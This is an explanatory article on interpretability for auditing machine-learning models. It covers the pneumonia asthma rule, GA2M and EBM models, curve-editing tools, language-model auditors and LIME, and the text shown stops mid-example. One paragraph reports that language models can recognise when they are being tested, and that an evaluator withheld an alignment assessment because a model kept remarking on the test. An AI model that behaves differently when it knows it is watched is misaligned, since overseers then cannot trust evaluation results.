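# Interpretability as an aid to human auditing of AI systems: the aim and the measured results

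## What is interpretability supposed to do for safety?

Interpretability, which many authors call "intelligibility", is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine-learning model produces its outputs. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer fits to example data such as past patients' records or a large body of text. A small model may have a dozen parameters, while a large language model has many billions. Researchers in the field try to build models that people can understand directly, and to explain other models.

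Interpretability researchers often justify their work on safety grounds. A person who can see what a model has learned might find a dangerous fault before it harms anyone. In this kind of search, called human-in-the-loop auditing, a person inspects evidence about an AI system and judges whether it is faulty or dangerous. The same understanding might also help people who use the model every day know when to follow its advice.

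### What a test score leaves out

Developers usually check a model by setting aside a random part of their data, training the model on the rest, and measuring how often it is right on the part it has not seen. High accuracy on this test set is good evidence about how the model will do on future data of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

A model can get right answers from the wrong evidence. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, recount how an image model for skin lesions relied strongly on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. The marks help the model on test images that contain them, but would be missing in a clinic where the model is supposed to help make the diagnosis.

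Newer and far larger models have the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 175 medical exam questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the accompanying image. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 66.28% with the images and 37.71% without them, still well above the 20% expected from random guessing. When the researchers replaced the wrong answer options with irrelevant ones, the score without images fell to 20%, so the model had probably relied on familiar pairings of questions and options.

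D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same data by the same method, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random numbers that start the training. The resulting models had nearly equal test scores but differed widely on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. The pattern appeared in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. If a sound model and an unsound one earn the same score, a developer cannot use the score to tell which one the training has produced.

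A language model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. This measures whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they behave differently as a result. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model (a judgement of whether it behaves as intended) because the model remarked on the test too often for the results to be reliable. *Interpretability*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, accordingly lists detecting hidden properties such as deception among the main uses of looking inside a model.

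### The reasons for wanting intelligible models

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018), a widely read survey, gives seven reasons why a good score is not enough, five of which bear on safety.

The AI may have the wrong objective, because developers have to specify what the model should maximise and some goals are hard to specify. Weld and Bansal borrow an example from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in which a hiring algorithm ought to serve productivity, ethics and the law, but nobody knows how to put the last two into a formula. Even a perfect score on a flawed measure would prove little. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue more generally that the need for interpretability comes from "incompleteness" in the problem statement, which they distinguish from ordinary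 uncertainty. An engineer can quantify the uncertainty of a missile's estimated position, but not a consideration that everyone forgot.

Inadequate features (items of input, such as a patient's age) can cause a related problem. A learning algorithm extracts all the signal it can from the features it has, so one of them can become a proxy for something nobody recorded. This is how a well-known pneumonia model came to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk.

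Conditions may also change after deployment. The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system for a dangerous reaction to infection, was used in hundreds of American hospitals. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that at a large academic hospital, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Sometimes the model itself causes the change. Lipton points out that borrowers can raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, which does not improve their ability to repay. Weld and Bansal expect intelligibility to help users see when a model has stopped working in its new surroundings. In the sepsis case, though, researchers found the failure by testing the model on new patients and did not need to understand how it worked.

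Their argument from user control concerns systems that infer what people want, such as news feeds. A user who understands why the system did something unwelcome can give it better instructions. The argument from legal liability starts from the idea that an AI makes fewer mistakes than people do, but makes some that no human would. After an accident caused by such a mistake, a court will want to know how it happened. The EU's new Product Liability Directive has since extended strict liability to stand-alone software, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). Courts can presume a defect if one is at least likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company must then rebut the presumption, as the law firm Taylor Wessing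 notes in *new product liability risks for ai products*, and a company that cannot explain its own model may find that hard.

Weld and Bansal's two remaining reasons are that scientists can learn from intelligible models and that people more readily accept decisions that come with an explanation. This acceptance can work against safety. The same survey cites psychological research in which people thought a claim more likely to be true merely because they were given an explanation for it. Barez (2026) writes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that "an explanation that makes users trust a wrong answer is a failure".

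Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that interpretability is unnecessary for systems whose errors have no serious consequences, and for systems that people have studied and validated so thoroughly in use that they trust them anyway. D'Amour and colleagues respond to their findings mainly by asking for more and better tests. But somebody has to think of each test. A tester will only run a stress test for ink marks if they suspect that ink marks cause errors, and Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that for complex tasks, nobody can list all the situations in which a system might fail. Interpretability is therefore most attractive for finding faults that nobody suspected.

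### Reading a model, and predicting what it will do

A glassbox model, such as a short list of if-then rules, is simple enough for a person to read directly what it has learned. A black-box model is one whose workings are hidden from the user or too complex to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for both proprietary models and models too complicated for any human to comprehend. The difference matters in practice because a company can end the secrecy by publishing its model, but publishing the billions of parameters of a neural network would not help most readers understand it.

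Researchers explain black-box models with post-hoc explanations, which are simplified accounts of a model's behaviour produced after training. Examples are a short rule that imitates the model and a map of the parts of an image that most affected its answer. Because these explanations leave something out, they lose some fidelity, or closeness to what the model does.

A common test of whether a person understands a model is simulatability, which is how well the person can predict the model's output for a given input. Lipton's stricter version requires that the person be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. By that standard, even a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, stops being transparent once it has thousands of features.

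Weld and Bansal propose a different criterion. A model is intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how a change to a feature will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. They add that anyone who can simulate a model can also predict the effect of a change, "but not vice versa". A made-up example with two features makes the reason clear. Suppose a lender scores the risk of each loan applicant like this:

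risk score = 20 + 4 × (late payments) − 2 × (years in current job)

Someone who can simulate the model can work out that an applicant with three late payments and five years in the job scores 20 + 12 − 10 = 22. To see the effect of one more late payment, they redo the sum with four, get 26, and subtract 22, which gives an increase of 4. This works for any model, linear or not, because the effect of changing an input from x to x′ is the difference between two outputs, f(x′) − f(x).

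Someone who knows the two weights, 4 and −2, but not the starting value of 20 can answer every question about how the score changes. One more late payment adds 4 points, and two more years in the job subtract 4. But the starting value cancels out when one score is subtracted from another, so this person can't work out the score itself. If the lender refuses everyone above 25, our applicant gets the loan with a starting value of 20 and is refused with a starting value of 30, even though the answers about changes are the same in both cases.

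The gap is a single number in a model this small, but it widens as models grow. Weld and Bansal describe a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative by which of thousands of words it contains. A user can look up any word's weight and know at once how deleting that word would change the output, so the model passes the predictive half of Weld and Bansal's test. It fails Lipton's test because hardly anyone could add up the weights for a whole text in their head.

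That half of the criterion is easier to meet than simulatability. The criterion is stricter overall because it also demands control. A clerk who knows the lender's formula by heart can simulate it perfectly, but cannot modify it if only head office can change the 4 to a 3. Once someone has found a fault, control is the half that matters for safety.

### Four steps from understanding to safety

The argument that interpretability makes AI safer has four steps:

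1. A person reads the model correctly.
2. The person notices the fault.
3. The person repairs the model or rejects it.
4. The outcome improves.

Barez illustrates the whole sequence with an imagined family doctor. An AI system suggests iron deficiency, and its explanation shows that it relied on how common the condition is in the patient's age group. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a smaller group in which the assumption does not hold, and says so. An AI agent then finds the responsible part of the model, edits it, and checks the edit for side effects. The example covers the full aim, but it describes a research plan rather than a working system.

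Each step can fail even when the others succeed. People can misread even a glassbox model. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which vaccination may have a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader could see a positive weight and wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu. Noticing a problem also takes knowledge that no explanation supplies. A doctor who had never met patients like the one in Barez's example would have accepted the same sentence.

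Repairing a model requires both access to it and a method for changing it. If a company offers a model only as an online service, users can do little except stop using it. Weld and Bansal doubt that there is a general way to transfer a correction from a simplified explanation of a neural network back to the network itself.

Another of Barez's examples shows, probably unintentionally, that the outcome can get worse even when every other step goes to plan. A patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. The explanation reveals that the model ignored the flight, so the system adjusts it to give more weight to jet lag. But breathlessness after a long flight is a recognised warning sign of a blood clot in the lung. The doctor would have read the model correctly, found a real omission and had it repaired, and the next such patient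 might be sent home to recover from jet lag.

The losses also multiply. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, given success at the one before, the whole chain would succeed about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). These figures are invented, but they show why evidence about one step does not carry over to the next. Researchers have begun to ask for evidence from the end of the chain. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should judge its work by the decisions it makes possible, and compare the results with those of ordinary methods such as retraining. They report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on this theme drew an objection from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) scores an explanation of a faulty AI agent by how well the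 agent performs after the repair.

### Auditing a model and working beside it

People can go through these steps in two different situations. An auditor examines a model as a whole, normally before anyone relies on it, and decides whether it is fit for use. A doctor or loan officer works with a model already in service and decides, case by case, whether to follow its output. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call these situations "debugging" and "teaming". They also count investigating an accident as debugging, although it happens after release.

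The two jobs call for different explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish global understanding, which covers the general patterns in a model, from local understanding, which covers the reasons for one decision. An auditor looking for bias needs global understanding and may have days to acquire it, while someone at a bedside needs local understanding and may have a minute.

Auditing and joint work also have different standards of success. An audit succeeds if it finds the model's faults, and one correct finding protects everybody the model would later have affected. Joint work is judged by the quality of the final decisions, including the many cases where the model was right and the person should have left its answer alone. So an explanation could help an auditor find a fault without improving a doctor's decisions, and could even make them worse if it persuades the doctor to accept wrong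 advice. Gyevnar and Towers therefore propose measuring debugging by whether people can predict an agent's next action or identify its goal, and teaming by how well the person and the agent complete the task together.

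## How can a readable model expose a dangerous pattern that accuracy hides?

The best-known case of finding a fault by reading a model comes from a 1990s pneumonia project. Researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to lower the cost of care by identifying patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They trained several kinds of model to predict who would die. One was a list of readable rules, including a rule that would have endangered people with asthma.

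### The asthma rule

The main dataset covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models could use 46 findings, such as the patient's age, heart rate and history of asthma.

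*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the two programs that made up the rule learner. The first searched the records for rules of the form "if the patient has these findings, predict low risk". The second chose the subset of those rules with the lowest misclassification cost, where the costliest mistake was to predict low risk for a patient who died. The chosen sets averaged 204 rules, so even a readable model like this one would take a person some time to read.

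The learner produced a rule predicting that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The paper prints two sample rules, neither of them about asthma. The asthma rule became famous two decades later, when *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described it. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project's neural networks.

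In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that his team took the rule to the project's doctors, who said it was probably a true pattern. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma may also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. This early, aggressive treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

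The 2015 paper states this explanation as fact. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), which Caruana co-wrote, says only that researchers "suspect" it. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on the doctors' judgement.

The rule was dangerous because the team planned for the model to help decide whom to admit to hospital. Used that way, the model might have recommended sending people with asthma home, away from the treatment that had made them low-risk. The researchers knew that their data had this general weakness, since every patient in it had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues state that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which was badly wrong for patients with asthma.

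A test score could not reveal the problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same care. Those with asthma really did die less often, so learning the rule made a model more accurate on the test. Caruana makes this point about several such patterns in his lecture slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. Collecting more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the rule.

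### Why the team rejected the neural network

According to Caruana and colleagues, neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the team judged them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression instead. Logistic regression is a linear model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive.

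Nobody showed that the neural network had learned the asthma rule. The 2015 paper states that "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too", but Caruana was less sure in later accounts. In the 2017 abstract the team was "pretty sure", and *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) says the network "probably did, too". The inference is reasonable because the pattern was strong enough for two other methods to pick up from similar records. But D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained on the same data can behave differently.

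Without looking inside the network, the team could have changed the asthma entry to "no" in the records of patients with asthma and checked whether the network's predictions went up.

Caruana and colleagues write that the team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, the network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. A team could switch each of 46 findings on and off in turn, but there are too many combinations to try them all.

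The team gave up some accuracy by choosing logistic regression over the neural network. Researchers usually compare such models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the bad outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Caruana and colleagues cite a wide gap on one of the project's datasets, where the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

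The margin looks less impressive in the original results. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, trained the models on up to 1,601 patients from a second, smaller study. Logistic regression scored 0.829 with 800 patients but 0.774 with all 1,601, perhaps because of how it selected variables. The readable rules scored 0.851 and the network scored 0.863, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the larger dataset, all eight methods had error rates within 1% of each other.

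So the team probably lost little accuracy by choosing a model they could read. But Cooper and colleagues argue in the 2005 paper that even small gains in accuracy matter for a disease as common and costly as pneumonia. A model that is slightly worse at identifying high-risk patients will also harm some people, and reading the model won't show who they are.

### How a GA2M works

Caruana and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this choice, with a glassbox model meant to be as accurate as the complex ones. It builds on the generalized additive model, or GAM, which statisticians developed in the 1980s. A GAM gives each feature its own curve, called a shape function, and adds up the values that a patient gets from all the curves. A GA2M also includes terms for selected pairs of features:

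g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The outcome y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death, p. The baseline β₀ is the same for every patient. Each fⱼ is the shape function of one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is the term for a pair of features, which a reader can view as a heat map. The link function g converts the probability to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Log odds can take any value, so any sum of contributions corresponds to a valid probability.

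Logistic regression is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line. A straight line cannot fit the relationship between age and risk in the pneumonia data, where risk is flat up to about age 50, rises slowly until 66, climbs steeply until about 90 and then levels off.

The most common version today is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) describes its training as "round-robin" boosting. The algorithm fits a very small decision tree to one feature, for example by splitting patients at age 67, and adds the result to that feature's curve. It then moves to the next feature and fits another small tree to the remaining error. After the last feature, it returns to the first and repeats the cycle for many rounds. Each tree uses only one feature, so the trees for age add up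 to a single age curve.

The algorithm also repeats the whole training on random samples of the patients and averages the curves, which makes them smoother. Caruana and colleagues did this 100 times for pneumonia and used the spread among the versions to calculate error bars for each curve.

With 46 features there are 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs, too many to read. According to Caruana's lecture slides, after fitting the single-feature curves, the algorithm freezes them, ranks the pairs by how well each would account for what the curves fail to predict, and trains terms for only the top pairs. In the pneumonia model, the researchers chose the number of pairs by cross-validation, which means testing each option on held-back parts of the training data. They kept ten pairs, for a total of 56 terms. One pair was age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest were at the highest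 risk, while among the others risk rose with age.

To make the curves readable, the algorithm then subtracts each term's average over the training patients, so that every term averages zero. Without this step, as *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) points out, anyone could add an offset to a curve and subtract it from the baseline without changing any prediction, so the curve's height would mean nothing. After the subtraction, a value above zero raises a patient's risk relative to the baseline, and a value below zero lowers it. An editor can also delete a term without shifting the average score.

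Pair terms bring back some of the ambiguity, because part of the effect of age can move from the age curve into the heat map for age and cancer. In his 2017 slides, Caruana draws the same GA2M in more than one way and explains that the algorithm is designed to keep as much of each effect as possible in the single curves. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) refers to purification, a mathematical method for determining how effects are divided between the curves and the pair terms.

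When a model chooses among three or more outcomes, adding the same curve to every outcome's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a reader can't take a rising curve to mean a rising risk. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) illustrates this with toy models whose curves all rise, all fall or oscillate, and warns that such graphs mislead people unless the software adjusts them first.

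### From the curves to one patient's risk

The model adds the baseline and all the patient's terms to get a score s, then converts s into a predicted probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

This illustrative calculation uses a simplified patient. The baseline is −2.197, which corresponds to a 10% risk. The patient is 86, which adds +0.35 according to the 2015 model's age curve. We assume that the model has learned −0.3 for asthma, that an expert would change this to +0.3, and that all other terms are zero.

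| Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted (0) | −1.847 | 0.136 |
| As learned (−0.3) | −2.147 | 0.105 |
| Redrawn (+0.3) | −1.547 | 0.176 |

Suppose a hospital treated everyone with a predicted risk of death below 12% at home (an invented cut-off, much higher than doctors would accept). This patient would be sent home under the learned asthma term, but admitted if the term were deleted or redrawn. Changing the term from −0.3 to +0.3 multiplies the predicted odds of death by e^0.6, or about 1.8, for every patient with asthma.

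### What the 2015 models contained

Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the old pneumonia records, with the same 46 features and the same division into training and test patients. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many large decision trees. The differences are small, but the readable model was no less accurate than the others.

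The model had learned the asthma pattern again, this time as a graph that anyone could look up. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, and proposed to remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed it. Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The 1990s rule learner had not revealed these three additional patterns.

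The other patterns are better evidence for auditing than the asthma rule, because the researchers already knew about asthma when they opened the new model and nobody had gone looking for the others. But these patterns were only suspicions, and the paper doesn't report the investigation needed to confirm them.

Some of the graphs revealed flaws in the data. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database had stored both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero. The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86 and a dip above 100. The authors suggested retirement as a possible reason for the first jump, were less sure about the second, and attributed the dip to the small number of very old patients.

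Their other model, a GA2M with 4,456 terms, was much harder to read. It predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, and was trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features. It scored 0.7833, almost the same as the best black-box method at 0.7835 and well above logistic regression at 0.7523. They examined its predictions for three patients rather than the whole model, and showed the six terms that raised each patient's risk the most.

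For one patient these were all drugs, including several used in chemotherapy, and the authors sensibly inferred that the patient had a cancer that was not responding well to treatment. This gives a doctor local understanding of one case, in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, but an auditor who has seen graph readings for 18 of the 4,456 terms cannot vouch for the rest of the model.

The same example shows that log odds are easy to misjudge. The six drug terms add up to 1.54, which multiplies the odds of returning to hospital by e^1.54, or about 4.7. The paper mistakenly says that they triple the odds.

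Caruana and colleagues state that the sorted terms give a medical expert "a comprehensive picture" of a patient's risk factors, but they did not test whether clinicians understood either model. They report no experiment in which doctors read the graphs, predicted the model's output or searched for faults. One author worked at a hospital and several doctors helped with the data, so the paper drew on medical knowledge, but it shows only that the people who built the model could interpret parts of it. Other readers may do worse, and in later experiments even data scientists made errors reading GAM plots.

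The asthma rule was also unusually easy to notice. Caruana remarks that nobody needs medical training to question it. A reader would be far less likely to spot a curve that was wrong but plausible.

### What the graphs cannot settle

A GA2M shows exactly how its own predictions come about, but it does not show what causes what in the world. Caruana and colleagues say so themselves. If they added or removed a feature and retrained the model, the curves for correlated features would change. They list five things that might produce a detail such as the jump at 86:

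- overfitting, where the model has learned accidents of the training data
- correlation with another feature
- interaction with another feature
- correlation or interaction with something nobody measured
- a real phenomenon, such as a change of insurance at retirement

They reply that the graphs are still valuable because they raise questions that people can investigate. A researcher could, for example, train the model on a different sample of patients and see whether the jump returns. Other researchers are trying to make the models themselves causal. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) uses GAMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. It warns that both can take a lot of computation to train.

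Correcting a dangerous pattern requires knowledge that is not in the model. The pneumonia data could not show how high the asthma term should be, because they included no patients with asthma whom doctors had sent home. Cooper and colleagues concluded that an ideal dataset would require randomly assigning pneumonia patients to hospital or home, which would be unethical. An expert can be confident that an asthma term of −0.3 is wrong for deciding admissions and still have little basis for choosing +0.3 over +0.6.

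Whether a pattern needs repair depends on how the model is used. Caruana argues that an insurer forecasting deaths under ordinary care should leave the asthma term alone, because it makes the forecast more accurate. The same term is dangerous in a model that decides who gets the care, and an auditor cannot tell from the graph alone which case applies.

Caruana advises against deleting the offending features from the data. He recommends leaving them all in, letting the model become "as biased as it can be", and then editing the terms. If the developers remove asthma before training, the model can learn part of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing, where a reader is less likely to recognise it. Editing the asthma term after training does not guarantee that the pattern is gone, because the pneumonia data also included a count of each patient's diseases, and asthma added one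 to that count.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, finds that GAMs are usually easy to interpret when they have a small number of smooth shape functions. For bigger models, Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance, for instance by how much the AUC drops without each one. But a term that endangers a small group of patients may hardly affect the AUC, so an auditor who reads only the top of a list sorted this way could easily miss it. Caruana and colleagues found that a mixture of several measures worked well. Their mixture includes the largest effect a term can have on any one patient, which should help reveal such terms.

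### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even if an auditor reads every graph correctly, another GAM trained on the same data and just as accurate may produce different graphs. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of training GAMs on ten datasets. The four best methods differed by less than 0.2 percentage points in average AUC.

The COMPAS dataset covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. Two GAMs had nearly the same AUC, 0.745 and 0.743, but race had almost no effect on the first model's predictions and a strong effect on those of the second, which was based on smooth curves called splines. The models also differed on whether a longer stay in jail went with a higher risk.

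The GAM that seemed free of racial bias did so because of how its algorithm chooses features. It was a "greedy" version of the EBM, meaning that it always improves whichever feature reduces the error most. If race is correlated with stronger features, a greedy algorithm can get nearly all the useful signal from them and leave the race curve flat. The predictions are still biased, but the bias now comes through features that look harmless. The ordinary EBM has to visit every feature in turn, and its race curve showed a much larger effect.

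Sparse models can also be less accurate for small groups. On COMPAS, the greedy version's error was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. Only 31 defendants were Asian, so the second figure is unreliable. On a much larger income dataset, the error rose by 5% overall and by 19% for the 271 people in the "other" racial category.

People find models with few terms easier to read, but Chang and colleagues show that having few active terms is one way a model can hide a bias.

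Chang and colleagues, who again include Caruana, recommend choosing the training method carefully. They favor GAMs built from trees, such as the ordinary EBM, because these spread effects over more features and can represent sudden changes. In intensive care data, the EBM showed a sharp drop in risk at one value of a lung measurement. The drop came from patients who had not been measured, who were mostly healthier and whose missing values had been filled in with the average. The spline model smoothed over the drop and distorted the curve around it. The EBM also showed dips in risk just above blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors start stronger treatment at those thresholds.

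The same paper documents a weakness in this recommendation. When the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based models still showed a jump at 225. So a jump may come from the patients or from the algorithm, and the graph looks the same either way. This is also true of the jumps at 67 and 86 in the pneumonia model. In a test of how well each method recovered known curves in the worst case, the EBM scored 38 out of 100 on average, while two other methods scored above 50.

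Each GAM's graphs describe that GAM exactly, so they are the right evidence for an auditor deciding whether to deploy it, as long as the auditor doesn't take a flat race curve as proof of fairness. The graphs are weaker evidence about patients or defendants, or about what a neural network has learned from the same data. The original pneumonia story relied on that last kind of inference.

### Tools for editing a model

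In 2015, an expert who wanted to change a curve needed a programmer. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presented a program that lets doctors edit curves with a mouse. In the paper's main example, a doctor selects the part of the pneumonia curve between ages 81 and 87 and replaces it with a gradual rise. Doctors can also drag a section up or down, flatten it, or make it rise steadily with as little change as possible.

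The 2022 paper describes the program's safeguards. While the user edits, the program recalculates the model's accuracy, overall and for a chosen group such as women. It also shows which other features the affected patients have in common. For instance, a change to the predicted risk of very old patients affects more women than men. The program records every edit, can undo all of them, and makes the user confirm each one before saving the model.

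A physician on the team used it to edit a model of sepsis risk in children, trained on 26,564 patients. Predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F (35.6°C) and was lower at 95°F, although a colder child should not be safer. The physician smoothed out that peak and flattened a dip between 103 and 104°F, which they thought might reflect doctors waiting to see whether fever medicine worked. They also removed several small dips at higher temperatures. A child whose temperature fell into a dip might not have triggered the warning. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said.

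According to the paper, a large hospital will use an adapted version of the edited model. Seven data scientists also tried the program for the study and found it easy to use and a good fit with their work. Neither result shows that edited models lead to better treatment. Accuracy on old records can't show it either, because a dangerous pattern like the asthma rule makes a model more accurate on those records, and a good edit may lower its score. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues described a suitable test, in which researchers would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the model and compare their patients' outcomes.

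### New models, and language models that read curves

Much recent work on GAMs aims to make them more flexible. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) lets the developer set a penalty during training that controls how far the model may depart from a simple sum of curves, whereas post-hoc methods such as SHAP divide up the predictions of a finished model. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) trains a spline-based GA2M without a separate step for choosing pairs of features. The model explained between 65% and 98.5% of the variation in four test datasets, but the paper supports its claim of interpretability only by displaying the curves. As in 2015, this does not show what readers would conclude from them.

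Another line of work replaces the human reader with a language model, which can get through 4,456 graphs when no doctor will. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) gives the language model one graph at a time, so even a GAM with hundreds of features never exceeds its context window. GPT-4 found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs, and the older GPT-3.5 found it in only 9. GPT-4 also wrote a summary of a pneumonia model, but this is a poor test of whether it can discover a fault, since its training data probably included the asthma story.

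Liu and Yang (2026) ran a stricter test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial, using four methods, including EBMs and neural networks. They then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. Some flaws reversed the effect of a known risk factor, much like the asthma rule. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, examined each copy three times without knowing about the planted flaws. It could only submit made-up patients and receive predictions, without seeing any curves or weights.

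It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A simple script found all 24, although Liu and Yang wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for. This weakens part of the original argument for readable models, because a patient auditor can detect a reversed risk factor in a neural network from the outside. With tools like these, the pneumonia team might have been able to examine their network instead of guessing what it had learned.

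GPT-6 Astra also raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because they were real steps in the model's predictions but too small to count. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws. Only 11% of these held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of features. When Liu and Yang first discarded the relationships that failed a check on the training data, 33% of the rest held up, about the same as for an ordinary statistical search.

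## Can an explanation be trusted when the model is too large to read?

Each input to the pneumonia model meant something by itself, so a doctor could judge whether the curve for age was plausible. A model receives a photograph as hundreds of thousands of numbers, which give the amounts of red, green and blue at each pixel. A curve for one pixel would be useless, because the same pixel may show a wing in one photograph and sky in the next. Recognising a bird depends on the combination of many pixels, but a GAM can only add up their separate effects. Text has the same problem, since "bad" has a different effect after "not".

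Weld and Bansal conclude that the known types of intelligible model do much worse than neural networks when there are millions of features, as with text, sound or images. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, measured the gap on photographs of 200 bird species. An ordinary neural network named the right species 65.0% of the time. The same kind of network was right 33.2% of the time when restricted to scoring small patches of the photograph separately and adding up the scores, which makes it a GAM with patches as features. Letting each term cover a three-by-three block of patches raised this to 46.8%.

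Anyone who wants the ordinary network's accuracy therefore has to rely on a post-hoc explanation. A complete trace of the network's calculations would be faithful but too long to follow, so an explanation has to give up some fidelity to be simple enough to read. Rudin writes, "Explanations must be wrong." If a readable explanation matched the model completely, people could use it instead of the model.

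One way to lose less is to settle for local understanding and explain a single prediction.

### How LIME explains a prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction of any model without looking inside it. The program works in four steps:

1. Perturb: it makes altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out random regions of an image.
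2. Query: it runs the model on every copy and records the output.
3. Weight: it gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit: it fits a small linear model to the weighted results and shows the user that model's largest terms.

In the last step, the program looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black-box model, z is an altered copy, z′ lists the pieces of the original that z still contains, and π(z) is the weight given to z. Ω is a penalty for complexity. In practice it was a cap on the number of terms, set at ten for an image.

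Suppose a model reads the review "not bad" and gives a 0.7 probability that it is positive. With only two words, we can try every possible copy (all the numbers are invented):

| Words left in | Model's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.7 | 1 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.5 |
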